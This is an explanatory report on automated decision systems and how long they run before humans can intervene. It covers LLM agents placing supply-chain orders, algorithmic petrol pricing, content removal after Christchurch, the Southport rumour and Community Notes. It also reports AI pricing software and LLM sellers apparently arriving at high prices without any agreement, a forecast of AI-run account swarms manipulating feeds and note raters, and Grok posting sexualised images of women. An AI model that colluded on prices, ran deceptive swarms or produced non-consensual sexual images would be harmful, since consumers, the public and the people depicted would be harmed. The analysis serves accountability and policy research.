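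Chen, Drezner and colleagues (2000), in *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain*, worked out how much this adds. Suppose that goods take L weeks to arrive, and that the retailer forecasts weekly sales as the average of the last p weeks. The target is enough stock for L weeks at that rate. When the latest week's sales, D(new), replace those of the oldest week, D(old), the average changes by their difference divided by p, and the target changes by L times as much. The retailer orders this change plus the latest week's sales:

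Order = D(new) + (L/p) · [D(new) − D(old)] = (1 + L/p) · D(new) − (L/p) · D(old)

If each week's sales are independent of the others and have the same variance, the variances of the two terms add up:

Var(orders) / Var(sales) = (1 + L/p)² + (L/p)² = 1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p²

Many retailers also hold a safety stock that depends on recent forecasting errors. Changes in this stock can only add to the variance, so the formula gives a minimum.

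With a lead time of four weeks and a 20-week average, the ratio is 1 + 0.40 + 0.08 = 1.48. With a five-week average, it is 1 + 1.60 + 1.28 = 3.88, so typical swings in orders are about twice as large as those in sales.

Panic buying, like that of spring 2020, distorts forecasts based only on recent sales. Suppose a shop normally sells 100 packs of toilet paper a week, and sales double for two weeks before returning to normal.

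| After week | Sales that week | Order with a 5-week average | Order with a 20-week average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 200 | 280 | 220 |
| 3 to 5 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 6 and 7 | 100 | 20 | 100 |
| 8 to 20 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 21 and 22 | 100 | 100 | 80 |

With the short average, the supplier's orders nearly triple, then fall almost to zero a month later. The first large delivery reaches the shop after the panic has ended. The program's arithmetic and records are correct, but it forecasts the next four weeks from two unusual ones.

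The ratio depends only on L/p, so frequent updating does not by itself cause the swings. A retailer who switches from weekly to daily forecasts and still averages over 20 weeks has L = 28 days and p = 140 days, which again gives 1.48. If the retailer instead keeps averaging the last 20 figures, which now cover 20 days, the ratio of daily orders to daily sales rises to 7.72. The harm comes from reacting to a short sales history while goods take weeks to arrive. However, a 20-week average takes 20 weeks to catch up fully with a lasting change in demand.

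The model has a few artificial features, such as letting the retailer return surplus stock at no cost, although Chen and colleagues' simulations suggest this makes little difference. It also covers only one stage of the supply chain. Repeating a ratio of 3.88 over three stages would give about 58, but the formula does not strictly apply to the later stages, because the orders a wholesaler receives are no longer independent from week to week.

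### LLM agents against student teams

Several research groups have recently let LLM agents play the beer game or a similar game. In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) gave each of the four roles to an LLM and compared the results with those of more than 100 students at Georgia Tech. Older models had costs roughly twice as high as the students'. Newer models, without special preparation, had lower costs than the students, by 33 per cent for GPT-5 mini and 77 per cent for Qwen-3 4B, which is small enough to run on a laptop. These percentages are approximate, because combining them with the reported costs gives two different averages for the students, about 5,900 and 6,900. With a spending limit and better information, the best arrangement cut costs by up to 80 per cent.

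The averages hide large differences between runs. Long and colleagues repeated the same 25-week game 30 times for each model, with identical customer demand.

| Model | Average cost | Highest cost in 30 runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 8,912 |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 |
| Qwen-3 4B after training on simulated games | 952 | 1,353 |

Because an LLM's answers vary, one run may have a slightly larger order in week three. That changes everyone's stock in week six and then later orders, so the runs diverge. The differences between runs were small for the retailer and large for the factory, and they persisted even when customers bought exactly four cases every week. Long and colleagues call this "agent bullwhip". Asking the model 100 times and taking the most common answer did not eliminate it, which suggests that the model had no settled ordering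 policy.

Simply limiting an agent's total spending to twice what customers would buy over the game worked much better, reducing Qwen-3's average cost by 22 per cent and its highest cost by 45 per cent. A real firm would have to guess future demand to set such a limit. Training helped even more, but only when one shared model learned from all four stages. Training a separate model for each stage on that stage's own costs made the chain do worse than with no training at all. This is discouraging because the stages of real supply chains usually belong to different companies.

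Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, compared how much LLMs' orders swung with how much people's orders did in two earlier studies. They ran each set-up 32 times. Customer demand varied randomly between zero and eight, with a variance of about 6.7.

| Players | Median variance of orders | With everyone's stock levels visible |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.7 | 11.1 |
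| DeepSeek-R1 | 12.3 | 9.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.1 | 20.7 |
| GPT-5 | 13.9 | 11.9 |
| People, UTD study | 20.5 | 17.6 |
| People, UW-Madison study | 30.9 | 19.8 |

By this measure, the LLMs were only somewhat steadier than typical people. The means are much further apart. Without shared information, the means ranged from 29 to 58 for the LLMs but were 1,148 and 8,434 for people, because a few human players placed enormous orders. The agents' main advantage was that they did not overreact as severely as the worst human players.

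In *MANGO Arena*, Amar (2026) got much worse results from three small, cheap models. Their retailers' orders varied 7 to 25 times as much as customer demand, compared with 6 to 7 times for a textbook rule. The agents often ordered nothing for a few periods and then bought a large batch, although the game had no fixed cost per order to justify this. Amar has not yet collected results from human players. When she repeated one game with the same demand, the supplier's ratio went from 8 to 134, so her three demand sequences are too few to rank the models or measure how each responds to a disruption.

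### A typhoon warning

*How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (Joo, Cheon and Lee, 2026) tested newer models on a rarer and harsher event than ordinary fluctuations in sales. The simulated supply chain runs from an overseas factory through a port to an importer, a wholesaler and a retailer, and each company places one order a day. On day 11, all four companies learn that there is a 50 per cent chance that a typhoon will close the port for three days from day 17. The estimate rises to 70 per cent or falls to 30 per cent on day 15, and the port authority announces on day 16 whether the port will close. The three-day closure is realistic, since container terminals in Shanghai and Ningbo stayed shut for about that long during Typhoon Dolphin in August 2026.

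Customers buy four units a day on average, so a closure would cut the importer's supply by about 12 units. With a 50 per cent chance of closure, the expected loss is six units. Joo and colleagues compared the LLMs with a rule that adds this expected loss to the importer's target and updates it as the forecast changes. A more cautious version that added half as much did slightly better.

| Who places the orders | Cost in normal weather | Extra units ordered when the storm heads for the port | Average effect of the warning system on cost |
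|---|---|---|---|
| Rule that adds the expected loss | 593 | 14.0 | −2 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 618 | 12.5 | +17 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 686 | 25.7 | +26 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 852 | 46.8 | +62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1,051 | 33.1 | +169 |

All four LLMs would have done better on average without any warning, though the difference for the two GPT models could be due to chance. In normal weather, all four had lower costs than the 1,284 incurred by a rule fitted to Sterman's human players, and their orders varied less than customer demand at every stage.

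Sonnet ordered less extra stock than Opus but lost far more, so the size of the reaction does not explain the losses by itself. An order took four days to arrive, so only orders placed on days 11 and 12 could pass through the port before it closed. Sonnet placed 27 per cent of its extra orders on those days and kept ordering more than usual during the closure. Its wholesaler also drew stock away from the importer, the one company that depended directly on the port. After reopening, the port could release only five units a day, and the importer's backlog tripled. Like Sterman's players, Sonnet's agents took too little account of goods already on order. They counted at most 27 per cent of these goods, compared with 34 per cent for the players and 47 to 90 per cent for the other three models.

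Joo and colleagues tested one wording of the instructions and ten sequences of customer demand, with the models set to reason only briefly, so agents might react less strongly under other settings. They also did not compare the models with people given the same warnings. Still, the experiment is a reason not to judge an agent by its performance in ordinary weeks. Between 44 and 90 per cent of each model's loss came from cases where the port stayed open, and a firm that tested its agents only on real closures would miss those losses.

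### Orders for nothing

A more mundane failure of automated ordering occurred in Amar's experiment, and it can be traced because she recorded every decision. In the first round, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash failed to return a usable answer 22 out of 288 times because its output hit a length limit. GPT-6 Luna failed 8 times because the service it ran on accepted only 20 requests a minute. The simulation treated each missing answer as an order for zero units and continued.

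These faults did not crash anything, and the orders did not look strange. Even after Amar had fixed most of the faults, the two models deliberately ordered nothing in roughly half of their decisions, so someone looking only at the orders could not have told an order of zero from a failed request. The outcomes would not have helped much either, because runs of the same game without faults already differed widely. Amar now records failed requests separately. A longer output limit and slower requests removed most of the failures, but DeepSeek still used its entire output limit on hidden reasoning seven times and gave no answer.

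In a real firm, this fault would leave plenty of time to respond. Suppose a shop with 24 units in stock sells 12 a week, orders 12 a week and waits three weeks for each delivery, much as in Amar's game. If the ordering program silently fails in week one, the shop receives nothing in week four and its stock falls to 12. If the program fails again in week two, the shelf is empty at the end of week five. If it fails a third time in week three, customers leave without their goods in week six. An alert for missing answers would catch the problem in seconds, and a weekly look at the order book would still catch it in time. Without either, the staff would notice only when the shelf was empty, and a new order would take three weeks to arrive.

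### What firms hand over to software

Companies have long calculated orders with formulas that people choose in advance. LLMs have so far taken over little of this work. According to Long and colleagues, most firms that use them in supply chains give one model one narrow task, such as forecasting demand or deciding how much to restock. Supply chains in which agents run every stage exist mainly in simulations. Long and colleagues think firms are unlikely to delegate planning to an agent that occasionally makes unreasonable choices, no matter how well it performs on average.

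Negotiation between agents is also at the experimental stage. Joo and colleagues cite work by Jannelli and co-authors in which agents negotiated with one another and reduced the bullwhip effect. Amar's agents could post public messages and mostly used them to share their orders, stock and forecasts. Her keyword filter found no offers of money to another company for a private deal, but it could have missed offers phrased in other words. The agents' rules also included a notice that someone was recording violations.

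Firms seem to give software more freedom over prices than over orders. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023) reports that suppliers of pricing software for petrol stations say most customers let it run without human intervention. The suppliers have a product to sell, but the claim is plausible because mistakes in pricing are easier to correct. A station can reverse a wrong price within minutes, after selling a few tanks of fuel too cheaply, while a wrong order may fill a warehouse for months.

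### German petrol stations

Clark and Ershov summarise a study of German petrol stations by Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024). AI-based pricing software became widely available there in 2017. The software learns from past prices, sales and costs, tracks competitors and adjusts prices continuously.

No public list shows which stations use automated pricing, so the researchers inferred adoption from behaviour. They looked for sudden, lasting changes in how many times a day a station changed its price, how fast it responded to competitors, and how strongly it reacted to oil prices and to the weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these four measures changed within four weeks of each other. About 20 per cent of stations met this test, most of them in the summer of 2017.

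A station might buy the software just when its profits were changing for another reason, so comparing adopters with other stations would not isolate the software's effect. The researchers instead used the share of each brand's stations that had adopted to predict whether a given station would, since a brand's head office may subsidise the software for all its stations, whatever the conditions at any one of them. This method fails if head office changed something else that raised margins at the same time.

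Adoption raised margins by about 15 per cent, but only at stations with competitors nearby. In places with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted, and then by almost 40 per cent compared with places where none did. Assad and her co-authors had estimated these effects at 9 and 28 per cent in an early version of the study, so the size depends on the method. The margin is only a small part of the price. If a station earns 8 cents a litre, a 15 per cent increase adds 1.2 cents a litre, or 60 cents on a 50-litre tank.

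The likely explanation is that quick reactions make price cuts unprofitable. Suppose two stations each sell 1,000 litres an hour at a profit of 10 cents a litre, earning €100 an hour. One cuts its price by a cent, attracts another 300 litres an hour and earns €117. Once the other matches the cut, both sell 1,000 litres at a profit of 9 cents and earn €90. If the low prices then last eight hours, the station that started the cut loses €80. If its rival takes six hours to respond, it makes €102 in extra profit before then, so the cut pays. If the rival's software responds in ten minutes, the extra profit is about €3 and the cut loses money. Stations that learn this stop cutting, without any agreement between them. In places where every station had adopted the software, stations became more likely to match a competitor's cut immediately but no more likely to follow an increase, which fits this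 explanation.

This does not prove that the algorithms learned to coordinate, and Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any software supplier or petrol brand. Laboratory results make learned coordination more believable. Amar cites experiments in which simpler learning programs, and later LLMs, arrived at high prices when they competed as sellers.

Prices at these stations could change many times a day, but the public did not learn of the effect on margins until about three and a half years after most of the stations had adopted the software. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) reported it in a draft dated January 2021, and the journal version appeared in 2024. Germany already collected and published every station's prices, which gave the researchers their data and also let the software track every competitor's prices. However, the authorities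 had no record of which stations used which program. Clark and Ershov suggest that the authorities take a census of pricing software and test algorithms in simulated markets before stations use them.

Faster detection would not have been enough, because competition law in most countries forbids firms to agree on prices but not to arrive at the same high prices separately. In 2018 Germany's Monopolies Commission, which advises the government, wanted more evidence before recommending any change. Meanwhile, drivers paid a little more at every visit. The software was very fast, but the harm built up slowly, as it did with the traders who race one another by microseconds. A regulator that knew about the harm and had the power to act would have had time to deal with it.

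### Oversight gap or physical delay

Petrol pricing meets the definition of an oversight gap because drivers overpaid for years before anyone could show it. The gap would have been nearly as long if the software had changed prices only once an hour, because most of the delay came from missing information and from a law written for people who coordinate prices by talking to each other.

Ordering is different because nothing in these experiments happened too fast for a person to follow. In the typhoon experiment, the importer had six days between the first warning and the closure of the port, and ordering and shipping took four of them. An agent that decides in two seconds gains almost nothing over a manager who decides in two hours. A manager could also approve every order, since there was only one a day. This would not guarantee better orders, because people playing the beer game make the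 same mistakes, but poor judgement is a different problem from having no time to intervene. Recovery was limited mostly by the wait for goods and, after the storm, by the capacity of the port.

The exception is an order that the buyer cannot cancel. Suppose a program orders 10,000 cases instead of 1,000, for delivery in four weeks. If the supplier accepts cancellations until it loads the lorry two days after the order, staff have two days to notice the mistake. If the order binds the buyer at once, the damage is hard to reverse even though delivery is four weeks away. The ordering program then resembles Knight Capital's router, and a review the next morning comes too late. The firm needs a limit that the software checks before it sends the order, like the spending cap that Long and colleagues imposed on their agents. Their simulations are weak evidence of how often this happens in practice,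 because each agent bought a single product and placed one order per day or week, while a retailer's program may commit the firm to buying thousands of products in one night.

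## Christchurch 2019 and Southport 2024: removing videos and correcting rumours

A social media post can reach a million people without physical delivery, so it can do harm sooner than a mistaken order in a supply chain. Software chooses which posts people see and learns from how they react. Two attacks show how hard it is to stop dangerous posts. After a gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019, Facebook had to remove copies of his video. After a teenager murdered three girls in Southport, England, in 2024, police and platforms had to correct a rumour about who he was.

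### How a feed learns from its users

A ranking program, also called a recommendation algorithm, predicts how a user would react to each post, scores the post on that prediction, and shows the highest-scoring posts first. Suppose a program gives 1 point for a like and 10 for a share, each multiplied by its probability. A post with a 5 per cent chance of a like and a 1 per cent chance of a share scores 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15. A shocking rumour with the same chance of a like but a 4 per cent chance of a share scores 0.05 + 0.40 = 0.45, so the program ranks it higher whether or not it is true.

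Social media companies keep their real formulas mostly secret. The major platforms did not give MPs a detailed, up-to-date description of these formulas, according to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Social media, misinformation and harmful algorithms* (2025).

ByteDance, which created TikTok, has published more about how such a system learns. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes software behind BytePlus Recommend, which ByteDance sells to other businesses, but does not mention whether TikTok's own feed uses that software. When someone clicks on or likes an item, the system logs the action and combines it with the data it already had about the user and the item. A training computer then adjusts the model to predict such reactions better. Every few minutes, it sends the changes to the computers that rank items for users.

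The full model takes up several terabytes, so the system sends only the parts that have changed. Each user and each item has its own list of numbers, and these lists change within minutes. If 100,000 lists change in a minute, the update is about 400 megabytes. The rest of the model changes slowly, and the system updates it once a day, at a quiet hour such as midnight.

Liu and colleagues used a public record of clicks on adverts to test how much a recommendation model improves when it is updated more often. They measured how often the model ranked an advert that someone had clicked above one that someone had ignored. It did so 79.66 per cent of the time with updates every five hours, 79.80 per cent with updates every half hour, and about 79.4 per cent with no updates. Updating every five hours therefore gave about two-thirds of the benefit, and updating ten times as often added only 0.14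 percentage points. People's interest in breaking news changes faster than their taste in adverts, so quick updates may matter more there. Still, the result suggests that a platform could slow this loop for a few hours in a crisis without ruining its recommendations.

### Seventeen minutes live, 1.5 million copies

The Christchurch gunman killed 51 people on 15 March 2019 and broadcast part of the attack live on Facebook. *Update on New Zealand* (Sonderby, 2019) gives Facebook's account of its response.

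| Time after the broadcast began | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 minutes | The broadcast ends, with fewer than 200 live views and no reports from users |
| 29 minutes | A user reports the video for the first time |
| Not stated, but before Facebook knew of the video | A user of the message board 8chan posts a link to a copy on a file-sharing site |
| Not stated, but within minutes of a call from the police | Facebook removes the original, which has had about 4,000 views |
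| First 24 hours | Facebook removes about 1.5 million copies, more than 1.2 million of them as users try to upload them |

Facebook took at least 29 minutes to respond. By then a copy was already on another company's site, so deleting the original could not stop the video from spreading. Few people had watched the broadcast, but it took only one viewer to save a copy.

Over the next day, Facebook removed an average of 17 copies a second, which no team of people could have done by hand. Software blocked about 80 per cent of them before anyone could see them, but the other 300,000 or so appeared on the site first, according to Facebook's *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack*. The company did not report how long these copies stayed up or how many people watched them. The 80 per cent figure excludes any copies that Facebook never found, so the true share blocked was probably lower.

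### Fingerprints and altered copies

Facebook could automate this work because it already knew which video to look for. Its software computed a short fingerprint of the video, called a hash, and compared every new upload with that fingerprint.

A simple way to fingerprint a video frame is to shrink it to an 8 by 8 grid of grey squares, then write a 1 for each square lighter than average and a 0 for each darker one, giving 64 digits. The software might block any upload whose fingerprint differs from the banned video's in at most 10 digits. Saving the video at lower quality changes few digits, but cropping it or filming it off a screen shifts the picture across the grid and can change dozens. Facebook had trouble with screen recordings for this kind of reason, and began matching the soundtrack as well. It also shared more than 800 visually distinct versions with other companies through an industry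 group, the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism.

A looser threshold catches more altered copies but also more innocent files. If the fingerprints of unrelated pictures were random, two of them would differ in at most 10 digits about once in 100 million comparisons, and in at most 16 digits about once in 26,000. A platform that receives 10 million pictures a day would then wrongly block about one every ten days with the 10-digit threshold and nearly 400 a day with the 16-digit threshold. Real pictures resemble one another more than random digits do, which would increase the number of wrongly blocked pictures, though companies can also use better fingerprints than this one.

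Even a correct match can lead to a wrongful removal, because a fingerprint identifies a file but not the reason for posting it. A journalist and an admirer of the killer may upload the same clip. TikTok told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that most of its videos of the 2024 riots were documentary or bystander footage, so blocking all riot videos would mostly have removed witnesses' footage. Fingerprinting also can't detect new material, such as a live broadcast or a new AI image.

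Meta told the same committee that its software had removed 99 per cent of 8.2 million pieces of terrorist content before anyone reported them, and TikTok gave a similar figure for 140 million pieces of content that broke its rules. These percentages cover only what the companies removed, so they do not measure how much harmful material stayed up or how many removals were mistakes.

### The one-hour rule

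Since June 2022, a European Union regulation has required hosting companies to remove terrorist content, or block access to it, within one hour of receiving an order from a national authority. The rule therefore shortens only the last stage of the response, much as a kill function does for a trading firm. Facebook took only minutes at this stage in 2019, once the police had called. The rule would not have shortened the earlier delay, before anyone told the company about the video.

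An order also names a particular web address, so authorities could not have kept up with 17 copies a second. The rule probably matters more for a small or reluctant host that would otherwise leave a video up for days. It exempts material published for journalism, education, research or art, and users can complain about a removal. But an hour leaves little time to consider the context, and a company that persistently misses the deadline risks a fine of up to 4 per cent of its worldwide turnover, so a cautious company will often delete first and deal with the complaint later.

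### A false name in Southport

In Southport, platforms had no single file to match. Within hours of the attack, people were posting that the killer was a Muslim asylum seeker called "Ali Al-Shakati". The name was false, and the suspect was born in Cardiff.

| Date and time, 2024 | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 July, 11:47 a.m. | The attack |
| 29 July, within hours | The false name starts to circulate |
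| 29 July, evening | Police announce that the suspect is originally from Cardiff, and later that he was born there |
| 30 July | Police state that the name is wrong |
| 30 July, by 3 p.m. | More than 18,000 accounts on X have mentioned the name over 30,000 times |
| 30 July, 7:47 p.m. | Violence begins outside a mosque in Southport |
| 31 July, about midnight | Police announce the charges |
| 1 August | A judge allows the media to name the suspect |
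| 5 August | By this date, police chiefs have decided to mobilise riot officers nationally |

The counts for X come from written evidence to Parliament by ISD (2025), a research organisation that studies extremism. ISD also found that the platforms' software had recommended the false name. X displayed it in a "What's happening" sidebar. Almost nine hours after the police had denied it, TikTok was still suggesting it to people who searched for "Southport", under the heading "Others searched for". TikTok told MPs that it had removed the suggestion on the evening it appeared and the search result the next day. Both accounts can be right if the suggestion first appeared on the day of the denial. A feature that promotes popular searches may also count people who only want to check a rumour, so a denial could push the name higher.

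HMICFRS's *An inspection of the police response to the public disorder* describes the potential harm in an emergency like the Southport attack as "near instant" once someone has posted the content. That is true of the first readers' fear or anger, but violence did not break out until 32 hours after the attack, and more riots followed for about a week. Officials had time to respond, though much of what they could have told the public was legally awkward to release.

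The police could deny false rumours about who the suspect was, but they could not name him because he was 17 and the law protected his identity. Contempt-of-court rules, which protect a fair trial, also limited what they could reveal about his background. In the Home Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), Merseyside's chief constable, Serena Kennedy, said that on 31 July, with disorder in several cities, she wanted to publish the suspect's religion because there was no suggestion that he was Muslim. Her force first emailed national prosecutors at 4:43 that afternoon, by her recollection, and sent a draft statement at about 9:30 p.m. Local prosecutors then argued against including the religion for about 90 minutes, and she took it out. National prosecutors emailed their approval at 11:30 p.m., but her team was preparing for the press conference and did not see the message.

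The next day Judge Andrew Menary lifted the suspect's anonymity, and the media named him as Axel Rudakubana, as ITV News' *Why can the suspect in the Southport stabbings now be named?* (2024) reported. His anonymity would have ended anyway six days later, when he turned 18. The Independent quoted the judge's concern that continued secrecy would let people "spread misinformation in a vacuum". MPs on the Home Affairs Committee later also blamed a lack of information, but Kennedy said she could not tell whether publishing more would have prevented the disorder.

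### What the ranking software contributed

Figures for the rumour's reach are hard to reconcile. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee reports that false or unfounded claims about the attacker had 155 million impressions on X between 29 July and 9 August, and that people saw the false name 420,000 times across social media, with a "potential reach" of 1.7 billion. But ISD found a single post containing the name that had more than 1.4 million views by 31 July, so the 420,000 is more likely to be a count of mentions than of views. The 1.7 billion is close to meaningless because it adds up the followers of accounts that used the name, whether or not those followers saw it.

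The committee concluded that online activity, including recommendation algorithms, played a key part in driving the violence. It had good evidence that the algorithms promoted the rumour, but weaker evidence that they caused the riots, because outsiders can see what a platform recommends but not what people would have done without the recommendation. The committee acknowledged this difficulty in its report, and the responsible minister admitted that policy in this area lacked a full evidence base.

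Some of the organising did not depend on ranking. ISD found that posts by far-right channels on Telegram, a messaging service where recommendations matter less, rose by 327 per cent in the ten days after the attack. HMICFRS found no compelling evidence that any group or network had planned the disorder, and most participants lived locally. The ranking software probably brought the rumour to many people who would not otherwise have seen it, but nobody has measured how many of them went on to riot.

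False stories spread fast even before ranked feeds became common. In *The Spread of True and False News Online*, Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018) traced about 126,000 fact-checked stories that some 3 million people had shared on Twitter between 2006 and 2017. True stories took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. Vosoughi, Roy and Aral attributed the difference to human choices because automated accounts spread both kinds at about the same rate. Ranking software cannot explain most of the difference either, since Twitter showed posts mainly in chronological order until 2016.

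Jonas Juul and Johan Ugander reanalysed the data in 2021 and found that false stories spread in almost the same pattern as true stories that reached the same number of people. The false stories tended to reach more people, as they would if each reader was slightly more likely to pass them on. The sample included only stories that fact-checkers had chosen to examine, which leaves out most ordinary news. In 2024 Ceren Budak and colleagues argued that the average person sees little false content online, and that most of it reaches a small group who look for it. This usefully corrects claims about whole populations, but it is less reassuring about riots, since the group that marched on the Southport mosque had about 70 people in it.

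### Fifteen hours to a correction

X relies heavily on Community Notes, in which volunteers write short corrections and other volunteers rate them. A note appears under a post only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. The software estimates this by fitting an equation to all the ratings, where 1 means helpful and 0 means unhelpful:

Predicted rating = μ + g(rater) + h(note) + v(rater) · v(note)

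Here μ is the average rating, g is how generous the rater is, and each v is a viewpoint that the software infers from past ratings. The score h is the approval that generosity and shared viewpoints cannot explain, and it must be above 0.4 for a note to appear. Suppose μ is 0.5 and the raters are equally generous, half with viewpoint +1 and half with −1. If only the first half like a note, the equation fits with v(note) = 0.5 and h = 0, so the note stays hidden. If everyone likes it, v(note) is 0 and h is 0.5, so the note appears. This protects the system from one-sided campaigns, but a note has to wait until both sides have rated it.

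*Collaboratively adding context to social media posts* (2024) found a median of 14.3 hours between a misleading post and a published note, and *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) found 15.3 hours. The mean in the later study was 65.7 hours, because some notes took many days. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) measured the stages separately for health posts. Volunteers took a median of 10.4 hours to write the first note and another 7.2 to reach a verdict, and 87.9 per cent of notes never received enough ratings for a verdict.

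*Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (2024) found that misleading posts received half of their first 36 hours' reposts within 5.75 hours. Only 13.5 per cent of helpful fact-checking notes had appeared by then. By the paper's estimate, total reposts would have been 53.1 per cent lower if every note had appeared after two hours.

That estimate can be used to calculate roughly how much each delay reduces a note's effect. If the reposts still to come halve every 5.75 hours, 79 per cent of them remain after two hours. To cut the total by 53 per cent, a note added at that point must prevent about two-thirds of the remaining reposts. If notes are equally persuasive whenever they appear, their effect falls as follows.

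| Note appears after | Reposts still to come | Total reposts prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 79% | 53% |
| 6 hours | 49% | 33% |
| 15 hours | 16% | 11% |

People keep reposting real posts for somewhat longer than this curve shows, so late notes may prevent slightly more reposts than it implies. Still, a typical note probably prevents only about a fifth as many reposts as one that appears after two hours. A study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, cited by Columbia Journalism Review, also found that posts with a visible note got fewer reposts and likes, and that the effect was larger when the note came sooner.

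Notes had little chance to work during the 2024 riots. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee cites a count by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, of 1,060 posts from five prominent accounts that had shared harmful or misleading material. Only 0.1 per cent, or about one post, carried a note. Fact-checks could not have refuted some of the posts because they were demands, such as removing Islam from Britain.

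### AI writers and human raters

In July 2025 X began letting people submit AI-written notes, as Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* describes. In February 2026 it added notes that its own model, Grok, drafts and revises in response to contributors' suggestions, according to *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026). Humans still rate every AI note before it appears.

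AI has increased the number of corrections. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) credits AI writers with supporting 86 per cent growth in helpful notes shown on X, mostly on posts for which no human had proposed a note. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3 per cent of all visible notes.

AI can write Community Notes, but it cannot make raters vote sooner, and the wait for a verdict has barely changed. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, an analysis of 423,915 notes by the R Street Institute, a think tank, found a median wait of 6.0 hours for AI notes and 6.3 for human ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Among notes with enough ratings, raters judged 88.8 per cent of the AI notes helpful, against 68.5 per cent of the human ones, so they seem to find AI notes at least as acceptable.

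Volunteers are also spreading almost the same number of ratings over far more notes. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026) reports that the number of submitted notes grew by 59 per cent between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while ratings per note fell by 35 per cent. The total number of ratings therefore grew by only about 3 per cent (1.59 × 0.65 ≈ 1.03).

AI could still shorten the first stage. If software wrote a note within minutes of a post and raters took their usual six hours, the note would prevent about a third of reposts instead of a ninth. It is unclear whether this is happening, because R Street measured the time to a verdict, not the time since the original post. Eight prolific writers also create a new risk of correlated behaviour. If several of them trust the same mistaken source, they could repeat its error in notes on thousands of posts, and tired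 raters might approve them.

Reusing corrections is a more promising shortcut. *Community Notes Across Platforms* tested whether notes written for posts on X could be used on Bluesky posts that made the same claim. Software proposed possible matches and people checked them. This is somewhat like Facebook's matching of copies of the Christchurch video. Once somebody has established the truth about a claim, matching can spread the correction. Claims are harder to match than files, because a post that spreads the false name contains nearly the same words as one that reports the police denial. Reuse also cannot help when a rumour first appears, because somebody still has to find out whether it is true, a problem traders also faced with false headlines.

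### Brakes for a crisis

Platforms have crisis protocols, under which they bring in extra staff, lower their thresholds for removing content and use their contacts with the police. During the 2024 riots, TikTok set up a command centre with more than 100 people working around the clock. Meta removed some 24,000 posts under its rules on violence and incitement, but activated its Crisis Policy Protocol only on 5 August, six days after the first riot. X and TikTok did not tell MPs when they had activated theirs. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, found that most services had acted rapidly but unevenly.

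British law gave Ofcom few powers to respond at the time. The Online Safety Act had become law in October 2023, six years after it was first proposed, but many of its duties were not yet in force. The Act does not let Ofcom or the police take down posts themselves, and most of the false claims about the attacker were legal. In December 2024 Ofcom announced that it would consult on crisis protocols. In May 2026 MPs were still calling for reform and the government was resisting, according to Lewis Silkin's *Online safety, generative AI and misinformation* (2026). The EU's Digital Services Act goes further and can require large platforms to adapt their algorithms in extraordinary circumstances.

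The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee wants platforms to demote posts that fact-checkers have identified as misleading. Demotion is milder than removal because the post stays up and a mistake is easy to reverse. But if platforms have to wait for a fact-check before demoting a post, they face much of the same delay that makes Community Notes less effective.

A platform could avoid this delay with a rule that applies whether or not a claim is true. For example, it could stop recommending any name for a suspect in the first 48 hours after an attack, unless the police have released it. Like a trading halt, this rule would not require anyone to diagnose the problem first. People could still post the name and their followers could still read it, but the platform would keep it out of the trending list and search suggestions. The rule would sometimes hold back a correct name, and someone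 would have to decide what counts as an attack. It also would not have limited the spread of rumours on Telegram.

### Swarms of AI-run accounts

In *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy*, published in *Science*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) warn that one operator could soon run thousands of accounts through AI agents. Older networks of fake accounts post similar messages, which makes them easier to detect. Agents could give each account its own personality and memory, write different messages for different audiences, and keep whatever wording gets the best response. Readers might then mistake a single operator's opinion for a widespread one.

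This is a forecast from a policy article, not an experimental result. The early signs the paper cites, such as faked videos and invented news sites in recent election campaigns, are evidence that people use AI to make deceptive content, but not that large groups of agents coordinate and adapt by themselves. The AI writers on Community Notes show that a handful of automated accounts can outproduce thousands of volunteers, but those accounts work openly and people rate what they write.

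A swarm would add a second learning loop to the one inside the feed. The ranking program learns which posts people react to, and the agents would learn which posts that program promotes. Suppose an operator tests 200 versions of a rumour and drops the worse-performing half every ten minutes. After an hour, or six rounds, about three versions remain. A typical Community Note appears much later, and a correction aimed at one version might miss the others.

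Corrections could also become a target. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), a review of research on the system, describes evidence that even a small fraction of low-quality raters can keep helpful notes from ever appearing. A swarm that got accounts into the rating programme could make them look like users from one side of the political divide and have them vote against accurate notes. The software would then treat those votes as disagreement between the two sides.

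## Grok's sexualised images, winter 2025 to 2026

Swarms of AI-run accounts are still largely a forecast, but in the winter of 2025 to 2026 a single account, run by the chatbot Grok, posted more than four million pictures on X in nine days. A large share of them were sexualised images of women. Grok made and published the pictures when people requested them. The chatbot was made by Elon Musk's company xAI, which also owned X.

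### Editing a stranger's photo in a reply

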